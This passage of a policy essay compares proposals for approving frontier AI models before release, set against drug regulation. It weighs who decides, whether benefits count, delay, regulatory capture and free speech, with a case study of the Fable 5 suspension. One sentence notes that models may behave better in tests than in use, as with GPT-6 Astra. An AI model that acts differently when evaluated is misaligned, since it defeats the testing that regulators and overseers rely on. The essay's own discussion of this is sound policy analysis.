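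Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a government agency with more power from the start. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as its model. A qualified outside body would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risks were "unacceptable". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the two men differ mainly on whether the government should be the only final referee.

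Anthropic (2026) set out the legal details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency could act in only four situations:

- the company has not completed or published the required documents
- its outside evaluator was not independent or qualified
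- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place

Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for a remedy, with temporary measures available in an emergency. The strictest version of these limits would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would have ruled out the June order unless Anthropic or its evaluator had already rated Fable 5 as dangerous. The limits protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they make the agency depend on documents written by the company and an evaluator it hires. Anthropic recognises that developers might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

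In the autumn, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, proposed the closest parallel to drug approval. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him saying on a podcast that a drug company has to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA. He called a similar process "the very least we should have for AI". An AI company would have to prove to a federal regulator that its product was safe before releasing it. He did not offer a plan, and lawmakers would have to work out what counts as proof.

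### Benefits are missing from most of the plans

All of these authors expect large benefits from AI. Hassabis hopes for new medicines, cleaner energy and perhaps an end to scarcity. But the tests in his plan, like those in the others' proposals, cover only what could go wrong, and a model's usefulness would not help it pass.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the company has to show | Can it stop a release? | Does benefit count? |
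|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Company, after an outside evaluation | Results of the evaluation | No | Not stated |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Passing scores on tests of dangerous abilities and behaviour | Only once passing becomes mandatory | No |
| Amodei and Anthropic, 2026 | Government agency, possibly through the courts | No significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | Yes | No |
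| Hinton, 2026 | Federal regulator | Proof of safety | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Gary Marcus, 2023 | Agency like FDA | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

The last row comes from an earlier debate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told a congressional hearing in 2023 that an FDA-like regime should evaluate large-scale deployment by "balancing risks and benefit". That phrase is the only explicit mention of benefits in the table.

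If a government took Hinton's comparison literally, it would weigh safety against benefits, as FDA does for drugs. A rule that required proof of safety without considering benefits would be stricter than drug law.

Amodei acknowledges that regulation makes products less harmful but also reduces their benefits, and he uses this trade-off to argue for a narrow law that covers four risks and only the largest developers. Benefits then have no formal role when the agency reviews a particular model. Koessler and colleagues described this arrangement as normal for risk limits in other industries. It is easier to defend if the limit is a number. Amodei's "unacceptable" and the framework's "significant" leave the agency to decide how much risk is too much, and it would probably consider benefits when deciding, without having to record them.

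He takes the opposite attitude to medicine. He worries that FDA and EMA will be too slow and too sceptical to handle a surge of good drugs designed with AI, since a candidate now typically takes seven or eight years to get through the process. He objects to delay because patients go without the benefit while they wait. Users of AI models also lose something when a regulator delays a release, but his plan for AI has no way to record that loss.

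### Why drug approval fits AI badly

The most careful examination of the analogy is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by two Harvard researchers, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of FDA's power. *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. Each power strengthens the other, because companies follow a regulator's testing rules when they cannot sell anything without its approval. A drug company also wants the regulator to trust it when it submits its next product. These incentives are weak in a voluntary scheme, which is a problem for Hassabis's first stage.

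Drug approval works under conditions that developed over many decades, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI yet meets them.

One condition is that the product stays the same. A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. Developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and each change may alter the risk. It is hard to say when the result is a new product that needs a new decision. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's framework would partly address this by requiring a company to publish a new system card when it offers the public a model that is materially more capable in one of the risk areas, or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, so this rule might not apply to it.

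Another is knowledge of what could go wrong. Doctors know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and roughly how often to expect it. For AI, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the known dangers, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for disasters they can already imagine. Models may also behave better in a test than in use, and this possibility made several of GPT-6 Astra's results hard to interpret.

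AI can also cause harm without being released, because thieves can copy a model that its developer has withheld, whereas a drug that fails its trials stays on the shelf. Approval might therefore have to start before training, or cover the data centres where the model is stored. Strict rules in one country also do little if a company elsewhere builds the same kind of model, so common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model sold in the United States, whatever its origin. TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

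Finally, responsibility for AI systems is spread over many organisations. Drug regulators deal with a limited number of known companies, and doctors, pharmacists and insurers monitor drugs once they are in use. With AI, one company may train a model, another may alter it, and a third may sell a service that uses it. The third company's choices affect the risk, but it may not know enough about the model to test it. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who studied the FDA model for the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, are among those who have considered requiring approval for these later companies as well as the original developer.

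Even with a century of practice, enforcement of drug rules has gaps. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another 8 for review. Banks get much closer attention, from more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States, and no AI developer faces anything similar. However, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners might notice it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

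Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they would have regulators acquire powers gradually, as FDA did. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect products and remove them from sale but gave it no veto over new therapeutic drugs. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962, after statistics and clinical trials had improved. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration, incident reporting and shared testing methods, could similarly teach regulators what to measure. Such rules might also spread between countries, as Europe used to ask for less evidence on medicines than the United States but later moved towards the American standard.

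The weakness in this plan is that it relies on learning from accidents. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst AI harms may create conditions that are hard to escape, and those who take that danger seriously want strict rules first. Drug regulators could learn slowly because most people survived each disaster, however terrible, and the regulator remained in place.

### Should a regulator ask whether AI works?

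The 1962 requirement suggests a different use for the drug model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has argued that regulators should test whether AI systems work, not only whether they are safe. FDA does this for every new drug, which gives doctors some protection against useless products and gives the public information that no company would have produced by itself.

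If an AI regulator refused to consider a claimed benefit without evidence from actual use, developers would have a strong reason to collect that evidence. Such a rule would have its largest effect on the benefit rows, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents leave nearly empty.

A general model is hard to assess this way because it has no single purpose to test. A developer could name a few important uses, such as finding software flaws or answering clinicians' questions, and provide a proper comparison for each. The regulator would weigh only those benefits and treat the rest as unproven. That would undercount the good a model does, perhaps badly, because people find uses that its developer never thought of. It would still be better evidence than a list of hoped-for benefits, and the developer could add uses as results came in, much as drug companies add indications.

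A stronger doubt is whether the rule would have made any difference to Fable 5. Nobody in June claimed the model was useless. The government and Anthropic disagreed about a risk. Evidence of benefit would have mattered only if the government had been willing to accept some risk in return.

### Delay, capture and free speech

Opponents of an FDA for AI made their main arguments in 2023, when the idea first reached Congress. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so a formal assessment would often be out of date before it was finished. It also argues that every approval would give opponents of AI a chance to obstruct the technology.

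OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. A 30-day review would take up 40% of that interval if it started only after the company had finished its own tests, and much less if the two ran together. A drug review of six to twelve months would span at least two such intervals. Hassabis and Amodei both limit their plans to the most powerful models, which would exempt start-ups and most everyday software. Neither says how small updates would be handled, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifier in under three weeks because it did not have to wait for permission.

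R Street also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it supervises. Complicated rules favor large companies, which can afford to comply when smaller competitors cannot. The warning applies most directly to a body that the industry pays for. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar point about Hassabis's plan in TechCentral, saying that a process limited to the companies solves their problems while letting governments look busy. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. He thinks international standards bodies in finance succeeded because countries that ignored them faced a real penalty.

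In 2023 R Street raised the free speech objection that a government that licenses AI models might end up controlling what people can read, because models produce text. Cato adds that officials might punish companies they dislike. The usual reply is that testing whether a model can help build a weapon has nothing to do with its opinions. Anthropic's framework would also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, bar it from considering anything unrelated to the four risks, and subject its decisions to quick court review. These rules seem to answer the objection well for a well-drafted law, but they don't address the powers the government already has. Lutnick's remark about "alignment" with US interests is vague enough to cover a model's politics as well as its safeguards, and no court tested it.

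R Street's own alternative is closer to drug assessment than most of the plans it opposes. It wants existing agencies to assess each use of AI separately, considering who is affected and what outcomes to expect, and to seek a balance that maximises benefits while minimising risks. Drug regulators do roughly the same when they assess a drug for a particular indication. This approach works for an AI system that reads X-rays or approves loans. But the dangers that worried the government in June come from the general model, whoever uses it, and no agency that supervises hospitals or banks would be responsible for them.

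### Written criteria in Europe, voluntary review in America

The European Union has gone furthest in making developers say beforehand how much risk they will accept. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models have to write down their criteria for judging whether a severe risk is acceptable. They normally define levels of risk for each danger, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and they have to leave a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable by those criteria, they are not supposed to go ahead.

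This comes close to the risk-tolerance step in EMA's PrOACT-URL guide, with the important difference that the company writes the criteria. Criteria written in advance still have some value. If the Commerce Department had been working from such a document in June, it would have had to say which criterion Fable 5 had failed, and Anthropic could have shown that the model met it again.

The United States had no equivalent in federal law when Fable 5 was suspended. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that an executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the government access to their models 30 days before release. The order says it should not be read as a licensing scheme. Cato argues that it became one in practice ten days later, because companies now know what may happen to those that don't cooperate. California, New York and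 Illinois have passed laws with Anthropic's support, but these mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

In the autumn, companies were still doing most of their own safety testing and deciding for themselves when a model was ready, according to the Financial Express. Much of the industry supported Hassabis's proposed body, and he said the administration had been receptive to it. But Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

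A new testing body probably would not have prevented the Fable case, because the government tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and the trouble began with a discovery made afterwards. Under Hassabis's plan, companies and the standards body would deal with such discoveries together, which would probably have led to a repair without a shutdown. But the plan would leave the Commerce Department's existing powers in place. R Street warned after the shutdown that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any AI company, and none of the industry's proposals would repeal them.
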